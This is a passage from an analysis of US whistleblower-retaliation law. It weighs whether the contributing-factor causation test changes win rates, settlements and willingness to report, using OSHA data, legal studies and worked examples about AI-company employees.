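Fines that large would make mistaken findings much more expensive, and by the engineer's figures the contributing-factor test produces 55 of them in every hundred cases. That many mistakes may be acceptable when the employer owes back pay, but they are much harder to defend when it faces a fine of up to 1 per cent of revenue. Unlike the proposed crime, the proposed fine does not require intent to retaliate. Congress would do better to require stronger proof for a large fine than for back pay.

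### Why supporters of the test want both

People who favour the contributing-factor test can accept most of these proposals, but they reply that a ban on retaliation deters nobody if employees cannot prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues say much the same about one dismissal at OpenAI, writing that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation" and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. Most of the protections they and their allies propose depend on employees being able to prove retaliation.

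| Protection | Does the employee have to link the harm to her report? |
|---|---|
| Ban on silencing agreements | No, using the agreement is itself the violation |
| Anonymous channel | Only if the company identifies her and retaliates |
| Equity in back pay | Yes |
| Visa protection, as Gitau and colleagues draft it | Yes, by a credible showing |
| Interim reinstatement | Yes, to the level of reasonable cause |
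| Ban on forced arbitration | Yes, but she can do so in court |
| Fines for retaliation | Yes |

A ban on silencing agreements would stop a company from suing an employee for speaking, but the company could still dismiss her and give another reason.

Before legal costs, the expected value of a claim is roughly the chance of winning, which depends on the test, multiplied by the award, which depends on the remedies. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer has a 30 per cent chance of winning under a but-for rule and a 45 per cent chance under the contributing-factor test.

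| | Back pay excludes equity | Back pay includes equity |
|---|---|---|
| But-for rule | $167,000 | $334,000 |
| Contributing-factor test | $251,000 | $501,000 |

Starting from the weakest combination, including equity in back pay adds $167,000 and changing the test adds $84,000. If back pay already includes equity, changing the test also adds $167,000. Including equity doubles the award in this example, so changing the test adds more than including equity only if it more than doubles her chance of winning.

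The calculation leaves out losses that a retaliation award may not repair, such as having to leave the country or defend a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. A better chance of winning a retaliation claim may make little difference to an employee who mainly fears one of these.

### Evidence that would rank the protections

None of these writers has evidence that one protection matters more than another, but AI companies' records could provide some. If equity keeps people quiet, reports should cluster after vesting dates and tender offers. If visas keep people quiet, sponsored staff should report less often than teammates who saw the same problems.

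OpenAI's 2024 promise to release former employees from non-disparagement agreements offers a crude test of whether those agreements were keeping people quiet. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online tally, listed seven people who had publicly said they were not bound by the terms, including some who had never signed. So few announcements might mean that something other than the agreements was keeping people quiet. But many may have had nothing to report, and Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined.

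Company policies also vary. In a January 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. If the terms of these agreements matter more than the causation test, staff in the same state should report more readily at the high-scoring companies, although those companies may also be more open in other ways.

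SB 53 introduced the contributing-factor test for covered employees, the ban on silencing contracts and the anonymous channel on the same day, so a rise in reports in 2026 would not show which one caused it. A state that changed only one of these would provide better evidence, provided someone counted the reports. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish how many whistleblower cases they receive, how those cases end and how long they take. Those figures would still leave out people who said nothing, who can be studied only through surveys or experiments.

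## Do employees win more often under the contributing-factor test?

Most employees who complain of retaliation lose, whichever test applies. In the closest comparison available, OSHA sides with them slightly more often under laws with the contributing-factor test than under a but-for law. But the rates differ more between laws that share a test, so the test may have little to do with the difference.

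### OSHA's results under both tests

OSHA investigates complaints under both kinds of law. Section 11(c), which requires but-for causation, accounted for 2,309 of the 3,243 complaints that OSHA accepted for investigation in fiscal year 2023. Four laws with the contributing-factor test bring in enough cases for a comparison. They cover aviation, railways, trucking and corporate fraud (the Sarbanes-Oxley Act).

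The closest outcome to a win at this stage is a merit finding, which means OSHA has reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. The table totals the results for fiscal years 2018 through 2023. When OSHA updated its entry in the federal data catalogue in March 2026, it still listed no later figures.

| Law | Cases closed | Merit findings | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court | Merit findings as a share of decided cases |
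|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) (but-for) | 12,957 | 105 | 6,966 | 2,443 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 | 330 | 60 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Railways | 1,318 | 20 | 895 | 113 | 122 | 2.2% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 | 1,226 | 201 | 56 | 2.2% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 | 466 | 83 | 89 | 1.9% |
| The four contributing-factor laws together | 4,551 | 69 | 2,917 | 457 | 267 | 2.3% |

Decided cases are those that ended in a merit finding or a dismissal. The remaining cases settled.

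Employees won 1.5 per cent of decided cases under section 11(c) and 2.3 per cent under the other four laws. The gap is small, at eight more wins per thousand decisions, but with about 10,000 decisions it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was not consistent from year to year, and in fiscal year 2019 employees did better under section 11(c). They also did better under section 11(c) if settlements count as wins, with 27 per cent getting something, compared with 20 per cent under the other four laws.

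Cases under six environmental laws also give reason to doubt that the test explains the gap. These laws use the motivating-factor test, which is harder on employees than the contributing-factor test. If causation rules drove the results, the share of cases in which OSHA found merit should be somewhere between the shares for section 11(c) and the other four laws. Instead it was the highest, although the number of successful cases was small. OSHA found merit in 11 of the 184 environmental cases it decided, or 6 per cent.

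### What else differs between these laws

Only the Secretary of Labor can sue under section 11(c), so a merit finding there can commit government lawyers to a trial. That gives investigators a reason to want a stronger case before finding merit. Under the other four laws, either side can take OSHA's finding to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the Department of Labor. This difference alone might explain why merit findings are rarer under section 11(c).

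The right to sue also distorts the figures in the other direction. Railway, trucking and Sarbanes-Oxley employees can move their cases to federal court if the Department of Labor takes too long. They did so 267 times in the six years, almost four times the number of merit findings under the four laws. OSHA took an average of 272 days to decide a complaint in 2018, when its rules allowed 90, according to the law firm Ogletree, and its number of investigators had fallen from 100 to 76 in four years. Employees with a lawyer and good evidence have the most to gain by going to court, so the cases that remain with the department may be weaker than average.

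Comparing section 11(c) with the aviation law alone avoids this second problem, since OSHA recorded no cases moving to court under either. The gap then widens, to 3.8 per cent under the aviation law against 1.5 per cent under section 11(c). This is the best evidence in these tables for the contributing-factor test, but it rests on thirteen merit findings in six years.

OSHA also turns away many complaints before they enter the tables. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, examined 1,744 COVID-19 retaliation complaints filed between April and early August 2020. OSHA accepted 348 of them, one in five, and dismissed or closed more than half without investigating. Other complaints come too late, since workers have only 30 days to file under section 11(c), according to the National Law Review. If OSHA screens complaints more strictly under one law than another,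 the win rates will differ even if its investigators treat causation identically.

### Why Sarbanes-Oxley employees lost

OSHA's tables do not give the reasons for dismissals. The fullest evidence on those reasons is a 2007 study by Richard Moberly, a law professor, which *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (Modesitt, 2013) summarises. Moberly read every OSHA decision on complaints filed in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, up to July 2005, and every ruling by an administrative law judge up to June 2006. Excluding settlements and withdrawals, employees won 13 of 361 cases at OSHA (3.6 per cent) and 6 of 93 before the judges (6.5 per cent).

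Those rates surprised people who had thought the Act unusually generous. Over roughly the same years, OSHA found for employees in 19 of 194 decided cases, or 9.8 per cent, under the aviation law from which the Act takes its burdens of proof. That is nearly three times the rate under the Act, though the same agency applied the same test.

Moberly also recorded the grounds on which employers won. Many decisions gave more than one ground, so the first three rows of the table add up to more than 100 per cent.

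| Ground for the employer's win | OSHA (324 decisions) | Administrative law judges (83 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline or other procedural fault | 21% | 40% |
| Outside the law's coverage | 50% | 67% |
| Causation, including the same-action defence | 45% | 24% |
| Causation and nothing else | 33% | 5% |

The last row matters most for the choice of test, because an easier causation rule can only help employees who lost on causation alone. At OSHA that was at most a third of the losers, and before the judges it was 4 people out of 83. The rest had filed late, worked for a company or reported a kind of wrongdoing that the Act did not cover, or failed on some other ground as well.

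These shares may understate how much causation mattered, because a judge who has found that a claim was filed too late doesn't need to decide why the employer acted. Some employees who lost on deadlines would presumably have lost on causation too. But the contributing-factor test would not have saved their claims, because it eases only the causation requirement and an employee has to meet all of them.

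The coverage cases, which failed before the question of causation arose, closely resemble the engineer's. One employee had reported that a company was releasing sludge water into the groundwater. The judge dismissed the claim because the report neither alleged fraud nor had anything to do with securities. Almost half of all complainants had reported something that OSHA did not describe as fraud of any kind, and they made up about four-fifths of those who lost because their report was unprotected.

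In the minority of cases decided only on causation, employees won much more often before the judges than at OSHA. OSHA found for 13 of 121 employees (11 per cent), while the judges found for 5 of 9. In 84 of the 121 cases, OSHA held that the employee had not shown that her report was a contributing factor, which is supposed to be the easy step.

Moberly suspected that investigators were applying the wrong test. Their manual did not describe Sarbanes-Oxley's burdens of proof accurately, and the Act had brought hundreds of new cases without more staff. A later audit found that between a third and a half of investigators had received no training on the Act, which supports his suspicion. Nine cases are too few to establish the judges' usual rate, but the contrast fits his explanation. Employees will gain little from a lower burden of proof if the people who decide their claims keep applying the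 old one.

Employees' win rate did not recover as people became familiar with the Act. In a 2012 follow-up, Moberly found that employees had won 1.8 per cent of the 1,260 cases OSHA had decided since 2002, and none in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The rate for 2018 to 2023 was 1.9 per cent, according to OSHA's tables.

### State courts and the pretext test

Modesitt, who teaches law at the University of Baltimore, examined whether these results were specific to Sarbanes-Oxley. She found 34 state court opinions from the first quarter of 2012 that dealt with the substance of a whistleblower's claim. Nearly all the courts used the pretext test. Employees won outright in three cases, or 9 per cent, all after a trial or an administrative hearing. In five others, the employee survived an early attempt to end the case, but the final outcome is unknown.

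Employees lost on causation far more often in these cases than under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employers won 26 of the 34 cases at the first level. In 13 of those 26, the judge granted summary judgment because the employee could not show that the report had caused the employer's action.

One of the 13 was *Vanderlaan v. Michigan Medical*. The employee had warned that billing at a medical clinic did not comply with federal law, and lost his job soon afterwards. The employer said he had failed to take a psychiatric evaluation and a drug test. He argued that demanding these was part of the retaliation. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that close timing, "without more", could not establish a causal link. Modesitt thinks that summary judgment was wrong because the evidence pointed both ways, and that judges in 6 of the 13 cases appear to have decided factual questions that belonged to a jury. Appeal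 courts reversed three.

The contributing-factor test ought to make a difference in cases like this one. Many federal courts would have let Vanderlaan past the first step on timing and knowledge alone, leaving the employer to prove the same-action defence. Seven of Modesitt's 34 cases reached a trial or hearing, and employees won three. If all 13 causation cases had got that far and employees had won them at the same rate, the total would have risen from three wins to eight or nine, about a quarter of the sample. This increase is a rough upper limit, because the cases that judges threw out were probably weaker than the ones that reached trial, and some would have failed under any test.

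The sample is small, covers three months and comes from a commercial database, in which appeals are heavily overrepresented. It also leaves out settlements, which may include many of the employees with the best evidence. Having read hundreds of such cases, Modesitt believes the results are typical, but she says she cannot show it.

She was more sceptical after comparing her results with Moberly's. Coverage was a serious obstacle under Sarbanes-Oxley but a minor one in the state courts, so employees in state courts should have done much better. They won 9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent before the administrative law judges. She wondered whether there was "something else driving the outcomes", and whether employees would keep losing at similar rates whatever reasons the courts gave. The numbers are so small that this is only a suspicion, but if she is right, a lower burden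 on causation would mostly change the reasons employees are given for losing, not how often they lose.

### Federal employees and other countries

Federal employees have had the contributing-factor test the longest, and they do not win often. *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021), a study by the Government Accountability Project and the International Bar Association, covers a year of decisions under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Employees won 7 of the 65 cases decided on their merits, or 10.8 per cent. Another 35 employees lost on procedural grounds, and including those cases lowers the rate to 7 per cent.

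Private employees in the same study, suing under various other US laws, won 5 of 16 decisions on the merits (31 per cent). The gap between 11 and 31 per cent could be chance, with only 16 private cases. If it is real, causation rules are unlikely to explain much of it, because many of the laws the private employees sued under also use the contributing-factor test.

Britain's test for dismissals is harder for employees to meet than but-for causation, yet they won 31 of 224 cases in a year (13.8 per cent), a higher rate than US federal employees achieved under the easiest test in common use. Some of the British claims presumably concerned harms short of dismissal, for which the test is easier, and tribunals differ from American courts in many other ways. The comparison is therefore not evidence that a stricter test helps employees, and national win rates are a poor guide to the law in each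 country.

The study's worldwide figures are even harder to use. Across 37 countries with national whistleblower laws, Feinstein and colleagues counted 80 wins in 379 decisions on the merits, or 21 per cent. Twenty-two of the countries had no reported decisions. Norway's law met only one of the study's 20 criteria for good practice, but the employee won the only reported case there. US law met 16 of the criteria, but employees won fewer than one in ten cases.

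Success rates also depend on what counts as a win. In Japan, only 1 of 22 employees won under the whistleblower law itself. Including cases that employees won on other grounds, such as the employer's abuse of its authority, raises the success rate to 33 per cent. An American employee who loses a retaliation claim may likewise recover something under another law, but her case would still be a loss in a count of retaliation verdicts.

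### Before and after a change of test

Comparing different laws or countries will always leave other explanations open. Comparing one group of workers before and after a change of test would be more convincing. There have been several such changes, but the published counts mostly start too late to make this comparison.

Congress gave nuclear workers the contributing-factor test in 1992. OSHA found in their favor in 4 of 140 decided cases in fiscal years 2003 to 2005 and in 2 of 93 in fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Those rates are low for an employee-friendly test, but the rate before 1992 may have been even lower. Feinstein and colleagues' count for federal employees also lacks an earlier rate for comparison, as it comes about three decades after the 1989 Act.

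Under section 11(c), the test changed in the opposite direction when OSHA's investigators adopted the but-for standard in 2016. If the test matters at this level, merit findings should have become rarer after that. The tables above begin two years too late to show whether they did. Merit findings fell from 2.2 per cent of decided cases in fiscal year 2018 to 0.8 per cent in 2023, but a change of test in 2016 cannot easily explain a decline that continued for years afterwards.

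California offers the most promising before-and-after comparison. In January 2022 the state's Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that judges must use the contributing-factor test, not the pretext test, for claims under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Modesitt's sample of 34 cases includes only seven from California, all before that ruling, and in three of them the employee lost on causation at summary judgment. Anyone with access to the same database could repeat her search for 2022 and later years, limit it to section 1102.5, and see whether such losses have become less common.

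Long before *Lawson*, whistleblowers won 63 per cent of the cases that reached a jury in California, according to a study of verdicts by David Oppenheimer that Modesitt cites. This suggests that juries were not the main obstacle. If the ruling has helped employees, it has probably done so by getting more of them to trial, which could have happened even if the success rate at trial fell.

### Why win rates can hide the effect of a test

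The contributing-factor test could help employees even if their win rate stays the same or falls. Suppose that employees bring 100 cases under the pretext test and win 10. Under the contributing-factor test, five of those who would have lost now win, and the better odds persuade another 100 people with weaker evidence to sue, of whom five win. Employees now win 20 of 200 cases, so twice as many people win but the win rate is still 10 per cent.

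Settlement has a similar effect. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in 1984 that the disputes that reach a verdict are not typical of all disputes. When both sides can predict the outcome, an employer who would lose does better to settle and save the cost of a trial, and an employee who would lose has little reason to go on. The cases left for a court are the close ones, in which each side has some reason to expect victory. Employees should win roughly half of these, whichever test the law applies.

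Suppose, for example, that 100 employees are dismissed and their reports almost certainly played some part. The chance that the report was decisive is spread evenly among them, from close to zero for the first to close to 100 per cent for the last. As before, an employee needs a chance above 50 per cent to win under the but-for rule and above 25 per cent under the contributing-factor test. Both sides know the rule, but each may misjudge the strength of a case by up to 10 points, so only cases within 10 points of the threshold for winning go to trial.

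| | But-for rule | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who drop the claim | 40 | 15 |
| Cases that go to trial | 20 | 20 |
| Employees who win at trial | 10 | 10 |
| Employees who settle | 40 | 65 |
| Win rate at trial | 50% | 50% |

Changing the test helps 25 more people in this example, and a researcher who counted only verdicts would find no difference at all.

The argument fits cases that reach a trial or a judge's ruling on causation better than it fits OSHA complaints. Employees win loosely around half of the cases that get that far, under quite different tests. They won 5 of 9 before the administrative law judges, 3 of 7 in Modesitt's trials and hearings, and 63 per cent before California juries. At OSHA, they win far less than half the time. The argument assumes that each side can judge its own chances and that losing costs something. But an employee who complains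 to OSHA may have no lawyer and little idea of what she has to prove, and complaining costs her much less than a lawsuit would. Her employer knows that OSHA dismisses almost every complaint it decides, so it has little reason to pay her to settle.

So the selection argument cannot fully explain the low rates at OSHA. But it does mean that low rates under the contributing-factor test do not prove that the test fails employees or that most complaints are baseless, as people on each side like to infer. Moberly likewise wrote that he could not tell from his own figures whether employees had filed good cases or bad ones.

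### What data would settle the question

The selection problem is smallest just after the test changes, when courts are still deciding cases filed under the old test. An employee who sued under section 1102.5 in 2020 could not have done so because of *Lawson*. Comparing rulings in such cases shortly before and after January 2022 would come close to isolating the effect of the test, provided the researcher also counted the cases that settled in between.

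OSHA could make its own comparison much more informative by publishing the ground for each dismissal. For Sarbanes-Oxley, separate totals for late complaints, unprotected reports and complaints that failed on causation would show how many employees the test could affect. Data on which employees had a lawyer would also help. According to its catalogue entry, OSHA publishes only totals for each law partly because of the Privacy Act, but a breakdown by ground would not have to identify anyone.

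Some workers, such as a truck driver fired after complaining about unsafe brakes, may be able to bring claims under both section 11(c) and the trucking law. The employer, the evidence and perhaps the investigator would be the same for both claims, and only the legal rules would differ. If OSHA often found merit in the trucking claim but not in the section 11(c) claim, the difference in burden-of-proof tests would be a likely reason, though the government's reluctance to litigate section 11(c) cases could also explain it.

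An experiment could remove that doubt as well. Researchers could give the same case file, perhaps one like the engineer's, to several hundred mock jurors or trained investigators and randomly assign each to one of the two tests. This would measure only how people decide a case already in front of them, but it would show whether the test's wording changes verdicts, which no count of real cases has yet done.

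The comparison within OSHA may soon be unavailable. A Department of Labor proposal for fiscal year 2027, described by JD Supra, would leave section 11(c) with OSHA and move the other whistleblower laws to a separate office. Offices with different investigators, managers and budgets would then apply the two tests, so a gap between their results would be even harder to interpret than it is now.

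## Does the test change how often cases settle, and for how much?

Most employees who get anything from a retaliation claim get it by settling. In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, OSHA recorded 4,570 settlements and 203 merit findings across all the whistleblower laws it enforces. Court cases follow the same pattern. The legal scholar Eisenberg reports that of 1,672 federal employment discrimination cases between 1988 and 2003, 962 settled and employees won 32 at trial.

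A causation rule could therefore help many people without changing any verdicts, if it changed what employers offer to settle. In theory, an easier test should raise the typical payment and may lead to some more settlements. OSHA's figures include the number of settlements but not the amounts, so we can use them to test only the second prediction.

### The bargaining range

An employee should accept any offer worth more to her than continuing her claim, and an employer should pay any amount below what it expects the case to cost. Suppose the engineer has a 20 per cent chance of winning $900,000 and would spend $100,000 on her claim. Her claim is worth $180,000 minus her costs, or $80,000. The company would spend $500,000 on its defence and expects to lose another $180,000, for a total of $680,000. Both sides can therefore expect to do better with a settlement between $80,000 and $680,000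 than with a trial.

| Her chance of winning | The least she should accept | The most the company should pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Her claim is not worth bringing | $590,000 | None |
| 20% | $80,000 | $680,000 | $380,000 |
| 40% | $260,000 | $860,000 | $560,000 |

If an easier test doubles her chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent, both ends of the settlement range rise by $180,000. If the two sides settle at the midpoint, she gets 47 per cent more.

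The range stays $600,000 wide, however, because its width equals the two sides' combined costs. They therefore have as much room for a deal under one test as under the other. They would fail to reach a deal only if their estimates of the engineer's chances differed by more than 67 percentage points.

The test can change how many cases settle at the bottom of the table, where the engineer's chance of winning is low. If that chance is below about 11 per cent, she would spend more on suing than she could expect to win, and a company that knows this can refuse to pay. Raising her chance from 10 to 20 per cent makes her threat to sue credible. This would help some employees who suffered retaliation but could not prove it, and others whose claims are weak.

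This arithmetic gives some support to the US Chamber of Commerce's complaint that employers have to settle baseless lawsuits. When the employee has a 20 per cent chance of winning, the midpoint of the settlement range is $380,000, though the claim would bring in only $180,000 on average at trial. The extra $200,000 comes entirely from the company's higher costs.

An easier test could also increase those costs. Suppose the company would spend $200,000 up to summary judgment and the other $300,000 only if the case went further. With a 60 per cent chance of ending the case at summary judgment, it expects to spend $320,000. If that chance falls to 30 per cent, it expects to spend $410,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $90,000 more to settle, even without counting any greater risk of losing.

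The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice, including who pays the lawyers. According to OSHA's manual, all the whistleblower laws it enforces, except section 11(c) and two others, let a successful employee recover her legal fees. Recovering fees would add $100,000 to what is at stake in the engineer's case. In *Murray*, the legal costs were nearly twice the award, so fees can be the larger part of what an employer stands to lose.

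Companies that fear publicity will pay more to settle. Employees will accept less to avoid delay and risk, since someone with rent due may prefer $50,000 now to a 40 per cent chance of $900,000 in several years. Some specialists GAO interviewed said fear of a costly legal battle may stop people from disclosing anything.

### Summary judgment under each test

The test ought to matter most at summary judgment. In Eisenberg's figures, 522 cases got past early dismissal and early settlement. Employers won summary judgment in 293 of them. In the remaining 229 cases, 129 employees settled and 32 won at trial, so 70 per cent either settled or won.

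If an easier test had let half of those 293 employees through, and they had then done as well as the others who got through, about 80 more would have settled. That would have raised the share of all cases that settled from 58 to 62 per cent. The increase is small even though the assumption is generous, since judges had presumably thrown out weaker cases. But this estimate leaves out any effect on the 833 early settlements, whose amounts must have depended partly on what each side expected a judge to do.

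Courts generally use the pretext test in discrimination cases like these. A Federal Judicial Center study of 78 federal district courts in 2006, summarised by the blog Abuser Goes to Work, found that judges granted 73 per cent of employers' requests for summary judgment.

The evidence on the contributing-factor test is much thinner and consists of individual rulings and lawyers' impressions. In *Feldman v. Law Enforcement Associates*, the Fourth Circuit upheld summary judgment against a company's former chief executive because he had not shown that his reports contributed to his dismissal. Littler (2014), a law firm that represents employers, called this a rare outcome. In *Yang v. Navigators*, the Second Circuit vacated a summary judgment that the trial judge had granted partly on the same ground, according to the National Law Review (2020).

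Littler's remark fits the theory but gives no rate to compare with the 73 per cent. The easier test also doesn't guarantee a trial. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, a digest of rulings, notes that the Fourth Circuit applies the same contributing-factor requirement at summary judgment as at a full hearing. Circumstances that merely raise an inference of retaliation are not enough to get past that stage.

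Winning summary judgment on the same-action defence is harder for an employer, because it must show that any reasonable jury would find the defence highly probable. Counting such motions in Sarbanes-Oxley and Title VII retaliation cases before the same judges would show how much this difference matters.

### Settlement rates at OSHA

The table covers the same laws and years as the earlier comparison of merit findings.

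| Law | Cases closed | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) (but-for) | 12,957 | 3,443 | 26.6% |
| Aviation | 484 | 81 | 16.7% |
| Railways | 1,318 | 168 | 12.7% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 436 | 22.4% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 156 | 19.4% |
| The four contributing-factor laws together | 4,551 | 841 | 18.5% |

Employers settled more often under the law that is harder on employees. Leaving out cases that moved to court raises the rate for the four laws only to 19.6 per cent, so those cases explain little of the gap. The six environmental laws, which use the motivating-factor test, fall in between at 21 per cent.

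These figures do not show that a harder test encourages settlement. Under the trucking law, the share of cases that settled rose from 15 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 38 per cent in 2022, although the test did not change. That rise was enough to put the four laws together ahead of section 11(c) in 2022, by 27 per cent to 24. Whatever caused it had a bigger effect on settlement than any difference between the tests that these figures could reveal.

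Section 11(c) also differs from the other laws in ways that encourage settlement. An employee cannot sue under it herself, so she has less reason to hold out for a better offer. Section 11(c) also puts no cap on punitive damages, which punish the employer rather than compensate the employee. The railway and trucking laws cap them at $250,000, and the aviation law and Sarbanes-Oxley do not allow them.

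OSHA can even settle a section 11(c) complaint over the employee's objection. If she refuses an offer that OSHA considers reasonable, OSHA may sign a "bilateral" agreement with her employer, and it records the case as settled. The tables do not show how often this happens.

The count leaves out other settlements, because OSHA may record a complaint as dismissed when the two sides reach a private deal and do not submit it for approval. OSHA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 also describes plans to offer mediation in all eligible cases, which may raise future settlement rates for reasons unrelated to the burden of proof.

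### Amounts and delay

A researcher could learn some of what employers pay by requesting the settlement agreements in OSHA's files, which are open to Freedom of Information Act requests unless an exemption applies. The parties can ask OSHA to treat an agreement as confidential business information and to warn them of any request, so a company would have a chance to object. Even a few hundred agreements would be enough to compare payments under section 11(c) with those under the trucking law, as a share of annual salary.

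Information on delay is better. OSHA's pending investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal year 2025, down from 187 the year before. An inspector general's audit found that investigations took an average of 279 days to close in early 2020, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. Appeals add more time. In fiscal year 2007, administrative law judges took about nine months on average, and GAO found that the Department of Labor's appeals board took from 30 days to over five years.

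In federal court, the median case takes 19 months to reach summary judgment and two years to reach trial, according to ABA Journal's *Workplace plaintiffs face long odds at trial, analytics data indicates*. The median employment case lasts under a year overall, largely because so many settle. An easier test does not shorten any of these waits, and it could lengthen some by letting cases go to trial that a judge would otherwise have ended.

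### What colleagues find out

An employee's colleagues can read about a jury verdict in her favor, but they may learn nothing from a settlement. OSHA lets both sides agree to keep the terms confidential, and its standard form includes an optional statement that the employer does not admit breaking the law. The form also provides for removing the adverse action from the employee's personnel record, which helps her find another job but eliminates one record of what happened.

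OSHA's manual has guidance on this problem. It tells investigators to seek a notice to staff or training for managers, especially when the employee is not coming back, but both are optional. At an AI company, the engineer's former teammates might see a poster about their legal rights and never hear that she was paid. If so, a test that doubled her settlement would not make them more willing to report.

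Some settlements also bar the employee from returning. Robert Whitmore, a former OSHA employee whose whistleblower case against the Department of Labor went to the Federal Circuit, settled at 66 and agreed not to apply for any job at the department for 15 years, according to PEER. OSHA now reviews such terms in other people's settlements.

In that review, investigators ask the employee whether the ban restricts her ability to work in her field and whether the money makes up for it. A short ban covering one employer is more acceptable under the manual than a ban that extends to every company the employer does business with. Few companies build frontier models, and they share suppliers and investors, so the wider ban could end a safety researcher's career.

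### Terms that OSHA will not approve

Garrahan (2016), in *New policy guidelines for approving settlement agreements in whistleblower cases*, instructed OSHA's regional offices to reject any "gag" provision that discourages an employee from giving information to the government. The current manual keeps the policy. It covers several indirect ways of silencing people, such as requiring an employee to:

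- notify the company before she contacts an agency
- state that she has never reported anything to the government
- give up a reward from a programme such as the SEC's.

OSHA may also reject a penalty for breaking the agreement if it is far larger than the harm a breach would cause, or more than the employee could pay. If a broad confidentiality clause adds only "except as provided by law", the agency asks for a plain statement of the employee's right to talk to the government, because she may not know what the law provides.

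The outcome is less clear if the company refuses. OSHA officials told GAO that they would keep investigating, but the manual also allows them to dismiss the complaint with a note that they did not approve the settlement. A dismissal would leave the employee with a private agreement and a gag clause that nobody had ruled on.

The policy protects reports to the government, so it would not necessarily let the engineer warn the public. OSHA's authority also covers only the laws it enforces, so it would not review a settlement of a claim under SB 53.

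### Whether an AI company would settle or fight

A frontier AI company has a strong reason to settle early, because a lawsuit would let the engineer's lawyers demand internal documents. Suppose the company would pay $2 million to keep its evaluation records out of the case. If it has a 20 per cent chance of losing, the most it should pay her rises from $680,000 to $2.68 million. Doubling her chance of winning still adds $180,000 to the midpoint, but that is now an increase of 13 per cent instead of 47. The causation test would therefore have a fairly small effect on the settlement price for a company able and willing to pay this much for secrecy.

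The contributing-factor test might still make such a company more eager to settle, because the company would have to disclose records of its own to prove the same-action defence.

The company might instead fight the claim to discourage other employees from making their own. This makes most sense if those employees would hear about a payment. A confidential settlement keeps them from finding out, although lawyers who represent employees may still notice which companies pay.

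The evidence suggests that early settlement is common, at least among employers in general. In Eisenberg's figures, half of all cases settled early, 8 per cent settled late and 6 per cent went to trial. These figures do not show whether employers settled to protect documents or just to save legal fees, and there is no comparable count for AI companies. OpenAI's dealings with Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner over their equity suggest that the company was willing to pay to avoid trouble, but neither case involved a retaliation lawsuit.

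UBS's long dispute with Trevor Murray is the best example of an employer fighting a claim. The bank may have wanted to deter other employees. It also stood to gain a ruling on causation that would help it against every later claim under the same law. A frontier AI company facing the first lawsuits under SB 53 would have a similar reason to keep fighting.

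## Does the test change who speaks up?

No published study has changed the causation rule for one group of employees, kept it the same for another and compared how many in each group spoke up. The closest evidence comes from surveys of federal employees before and after Congress eased their burden of proof in 1989. Other research covers things that make reporting less risky or more expected, such as unemployment benefits and a duty to report. Together, this evidence suggests that fear of losing their jobs keeps some people quiet, but that changing the burden of proof does little to relieve that fear.

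### How a rule could reach someone who has not spoken

A causation rule can improve an employee's odds of winning if the company retaliates, or make the company less likely to retaliate.

Better odds can influence the engineer only if she knows about them before she decides, or asks a lawyer who does. She probably consulted nobody before she told her manager. Someone planning to go to a regulator is more likely to get advice first, so the rule is more likely to affect that decision.

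The burden-of-proof rule affects the company whether or not an employee knows about it, because the company's lawyers read the statutes and may tell managers to wait, or to collect better evidence, before dismissing someone who has complained. At Trevor Murray's trial, a human resources manager at UBS described such a delay. Other employees will become more willing to speak up only once they notice that people who report concerns keep their jobs.

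### Better odds against $2 million in equity

To change who speaks up, either effect also has to be large compared with what the employee could lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

Suppose an employee would forfeit $2 million in equity if her company dismissed her, and could recover $600,000 by winning a retaliation claim. She has a 20 per cent chance of winning under a but-for rule and a 35 per cent chance under the contributing-factor test. The table shows her expected loss after dismissal, with a second column for a law that lets her recover all of the equity.

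| Chance of winning | She can recover $600,000 | She can recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.88 million | $1.6 million |
| 35% | $1.79 million | $1.3 million |

If she can recover only $600,000, the easier test cuts her expected loss by $90,000, or about 5 per cent. Few people too frightened to risk $1.88 million would risk $1.79 million. If she can recover the equity, the easier test cuts her expected loss by $300,000, or 19 per cent, which might change more minds.

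An employee deciding whether to report doesn't yet know whether the company will dismiss her. If she puts the chance at 30 per cent and can recover $600,000 if she wins, her expected loss is $564,000 under the but-for rule and $537,000 under the contributing-factor test. The easier test therefore reduces her expected loss by only $27,000.

If the easier test also makes the company more cautious, so that the chance of dismissal falls from 30 to 25 per cent, her expected loss falls by about another $90,000. A fall of just one and a half percentage points in the chance of dismissal would be worth as much to her as the 15-point rise in her chance of winning. So if the test affects whether staff speak up at all, it may do so mainly by making employers less likely to dismiss them.

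It is less clear why the test would restrain a rich company. It adds $90,000 to what the company can expect to pay her, about two months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Higher legal costs and the risk of having to hand over internal documents would add some restraint, but most of the effect would have to come from the caution of the company's lawyers.

The example leaves out salary, visas, legal fees and years of waiting, all of which make $90,000 look smaller. It also leaves out people's reasons for speaking up despite the risks. A small change could still persuade some employees who are almost ready to report.

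### When losing a job costs less

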